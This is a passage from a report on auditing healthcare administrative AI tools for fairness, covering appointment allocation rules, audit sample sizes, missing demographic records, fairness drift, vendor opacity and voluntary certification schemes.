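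A cross-group measure would reveal this because it gives the chance that a sick person from one group ranks above a healthy person from the other. Here, that chance is zero for the sick people in B. Wang and colleagues extend the measure to the time until an event, using partial data from people who leave before the event happens. Their version could suit a waiting list, although they tested it on heart disease, where it detected gaps that existing measures had missed.

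When places are scarce, separation can greatly reduce the number of appointments that go to sick people. In the earlier example of 100 specialist appointments, 100 of the 1,000 people in each group were sick, but the highest scores were 55% in group A and 30% in group B, whose records were incomplete. The table compares ways of sharing out the appointments and adds a case in which B's records are so poor that everyone in the group has a score of 10%.

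| Rule | Appointments for A and B | People with the disease reached | The same, if B's records are very poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores first | 100 and 0 | 55 | 55 (100 and 0) |
| Reach the same share of sick people in each group | 35 and 65 | 39 | 17 (15 and 85) |
| Reach the same share of those within reach in each group | 50 and 50 | 43 | 33 (50 and 50) |

The second rule, called equal opportunity, gives most appointments to the group the model has the least information about. Bachmat and Livni Navon show that the loss can grow without limit as one group's records get worse. They propose the third rule, which counts only the sick people in each group whom the hospital could have reached by giving that group every appointment. This count is 55 in group A and 30 in group B, or 10 if B's records are very poor. With two groups, this rule always reaches at least half as many people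 as ranking by score alone.

They also adapt proportional fairness, which maximizes the product of the groups' results. The product is zero if either group gets nothing, so the rule never shuts a group out. In this example it also splits the appointments equally. A hospital might reasonably use one of these rules while it improves group B's records.

### How many patients an audit needs

A small audit can easily mistake chance for a gap, or miss a real one. Suppose an insurer denies 20% of requests from one group and 25% from another. Auditors usually want a 5% significance level, meaning that they would report a gap only 5% of the time if none existed. They also want 80% power, meaning that they would detect the real gap 80% of the time. With denial rates p₁ and p₂, the number of people needed in each group is:

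n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. For rates of 20% and 25%, n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1875) / 0.0025, or about 1,100 people per group. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, detecting a difference between 20% and 30% takes only about 290 per group.

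A small hospital may never reach these numbers. Suppose it sends insurers 600 requests a year, 60 of them for patients who need an interpreter. The large comparison group slightly reduces the number of requests needed from these patients, but the hospital would still need about 640, which would take nearly 11 years to collect. With one year's data, it could reliably detect a gap only if insurers denied about 38% of these patients' requests, compared with 20% of everyone else's. A report of "no significant difference" from such a hospital is therefore very weak evidence that there is no gap.

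Appeals provide even smaller samples. If an insurer denies 20% of 1,100 requests and patients appeal 18% of the denials, as in the inspector general's nursing facility figures, the auditor has about 40 appeals to study. Testing many groups, by contrast, raises the risk of false alarms. With ten separate comparisons at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%.

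The UC Davis framework advises health systems to share data with other institutions when a group is too small. Sharing works best if the institutions all use the tool in the same way, since a gap at one clinic can disappear in the average. A vendor with hundreds of customers could run the comparison more easily than any one customer. A small hospital can also review individual cases. If an insurer denied 15 requests for patients who need an interpreter, an independent doctor could read all 15 in a few days and might find a serious error without any statistics.

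### Missing records, drift and closed models

An audit that compares groups depends on records of who belongs to each group, and those records can be wrong. For *Perspectives on healthcare artificial intelligence policy from health equity professionals*, Ferryman and Kane (2026) interviewed 22 people who work on health disparities. One of them, a Black woman with a PhD, had found that her medical record listed her education as less than a high school diploma.

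Missing data can hide the patients who are treated worst. Suppose 100 of a clinic's 1,000 patients need an interpreter, but only 60 of them have this on their record. Staff plan ahead for those 60, who wait 25 minutes on average. The other 40 wait 50 minutes while someone finds an interpreter, and everyone else waits 20. The true averages are 35 minutes for patients who need an interpreter and 20 for the rest. An auditor relying on the records would count the 40 among the rest, compare 25 minutes with about 21, and conclude that the clinic was doing well.

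The clinic could find the other 40 by asking a random sample of patients about their language and any disability. Neighbourhood data can stand in for income but not for language or disability.

A tool that passes its first audit can get worse later because patients change, vendors update their models, and managers move cut-offs. Rebocho and colleagues use the term "fairness drift" for a gap between groups that opens over time. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* reports that in 2024, 79% of hospitals with predictive AI monitored it after launch. That figure may include hospitals that monitored only a few of their models, as the same survey's broader testing figures do. For a booking tool, a monthly chart of average waits by group would catch most drift, and the clinic should run an extra check after any update or new cut-off. If the tool's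 own decisions shape the data, the clinic will also need to make random exceptions to those decisions.

Many hospitals cannot inspect the models they use. Richwine and colleagues found that among hospitals with predictive AI in 2025, 74% used models from their record system's vendor and 68% used models from other companies. Epic's sepsis model, a clinical tool, shows the danger of trusting a vendor. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, hundreds of US hospitals used it before it had been independently evaluated. A study of 38,455 hospital stays then found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors had not noticed, because they see alerts one patient at a time.

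Auditors can measure that kind of failure with only the model's outputs and the patients' outcomes. A hospital can also measure waits or denials without seeing a vendor's formula, as long as its contract gives it the scores and a log of what the software did. Finding the cause of a gap is harder, but if the vendor allows it, auditors can submit records for invented patients who differ in one detail and see whether the score changes.

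### What audits have achieved

Published research shows that developers can make models look fairer in old data, but provides little evidence on whether patients benefit. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 studies from before December 2022. In 30 of them, the researchers reported that their method had reduced bias. But they had no common definition of success, and none tested their method in real care or asked patients or others how large a reduction would matter. The reviewers also suspect that failed attempts often go unpublished.

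Even the count of successes is rough. The review lists Obermeyer's study as one of two that observed no effect, although the relabelled cost score closed most of the racial gap in Optum's national data.

Very little of this research concerns administrative tools. Gadhoumi and colleagues excluded studies without a clinical application, and only 11% of the studies they kept dealt with health care use, the subject closest to allocation. The review by Rebocho and colleagues runs to January 2026, but much of the official guidance it covers was written for medical devices. It also reports that few developers test for fairness, despite wide agreement that such testing matters.

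The best evidence on administrative tools still comes from a few cases. The relabelled cost score and the revised scheduling objective both narrowed a racial gap in recorded data. UC Davis mainly measured how well its score predicted, which does not show whether more patients from the underestimated groups got a care manager. MetroHealth's trial measured a benefit to patients, but it tested phone calls rather than an audit. No published study seems to have taken an administrative tool through all seven steps and then shown that the disadvantaged group got care sooner.

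A fix may fail, so hospitals have reason to measure again after each one. That risk is a weak reason to skip audits, because a hospital that finds a 30% gap in waiting times has learned something useful even if its first fix fails.

### Voluntary schemes and who can afford them

*The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* is guidance for hospitals from the Joint Commission, the main US hospital accreditor, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which brings together clinicians and industry. CHAI (2025) announced it in September 2025. The guidance explicitly covers scheduling, coding, billing and prior authorization. Its recommendations are to set up oversight of AI, train staff, protect data, tell patients about AI where appropriate, check for bias, monitor tools after launch and report safety problems confidentially to an independent body.

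Some of its advice would help with the problems above. Before buying a tool, a hospital should ask how the vendor tested it, which groups the bias checks covered, and whether the vendor will validate it on a sample that resembles the hospital's patients.

But the guidance is ambiguous about administrative tools that can affect whether patients get care. Its section on bias singles out tools that may "limit access to care", while its section on monitoring lets hospitals check tools only "periodically" if they simply help with administrative tasks. The guidance tells hospitals to start by considering how close a tool is to decisions about patient care, and double-booking software looks harmless by that standard.

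In June 2026 the Joint Commission began offering a voluntary certification that assesses a hospital's practices but does not validate any AI product (Becker's Hospital Review, *15 Joint Commission moves in 2026*, 2026). A certified hospital could therefore still be using a biased score. In August, URAC, another accreditor, announced its first health care AI accreditations, to three companies (Pennic, *URAC Awards First Health Care Artificial Intelligence Accreditations*, 2026).

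The Joint Commission's leaders said they designed its AI certification for small rural clinics as well as major health systems (Olsen, 2026, *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?*). The first health system to earn it, Hackensack Meridian Health in New Jersey, had been refining its AI governance for years (Hughes, 2026, *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission's responsible health AI certification*). This is only one early case, but organizations that already work on AI governance will probably find certification easiest.

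Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026), in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, doubt that many hospitals can comply. They write that nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, while Richwine and colleagues put the national share at 51%. By either estimate, many hospitals are unlikely to have a data scientist to spare. The UC Davis team, in a system with 2,200 physicians, met regularly for two years to create its framework and apply it to one model. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review from October 2026, also finds that most hospitals lack the trained staff and infrastructure to oversee AI.

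The guidance could still affect hospitals that ignore it. Palmieri and colleagues expect courts to consult it when deciding whether a hospital took reasonable care, though judges may make allowances for a hospital with few resources.

They also question why thousands of hospitals should repeat the same tests. Hospitals rely on state licensing to establish that a doctor is competent, but no agency does this for AI. CHAI has proposed a network of private laboratories to vet models. The Biden administration supported the idea, and the Trump administration opposes it. Critics worry that CHAI, which has many industry members, would become an unofficial regulator and protect the dominant vendors.

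Shared testing would save the most work on questions that have the same answer everywhere, such as what label a model predicts and which inputs it uses. It could not show what a particular clinic does with the score. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* similarly suggests that small organizations could reuse technical assessments but judge local effects themselves. They could rely on an existing patient advisory group, standard templates and the person already in charge of safety.

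### Which tools to review

One strong argument for reviewing every tool is that nobody can be sure in advance which ones are harmless. A hospital may find a new use for a tool's output after buying it, as with the billing codes discussed earlier. A rule that exempts "administrative" tools would exempt most of the harmful ones described here.

The argument against auditing every tool is the amount of work it would take. Richwine and colleagues found that hospitals with AI used it for about nine of the 16 purposes in the survey, and one purpose can involve several products. If a hospital had 40 tools and a full audit took 150 hours, auditing them all would take 6,000 hours, or more than three full-time jobs for a year. A small hospital required to do this would probably complete the paperwork without measuring anything.

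The same staff would be better used to screen every tool briefly and fully audit only those that affect access. The screening should establish whether the output can change who gets care, how soon, how much or at what price, and what happens to people the cut-off excludes. If screening takes two hours per tool and six tools need a full audit, the total is 980 hours. Staff should repeat the screening whenever someone finds a new use for a tool's output. They could also fully audit one of the other 34 tools each year, chosen at random, to check whether the screening misses harmful ones.
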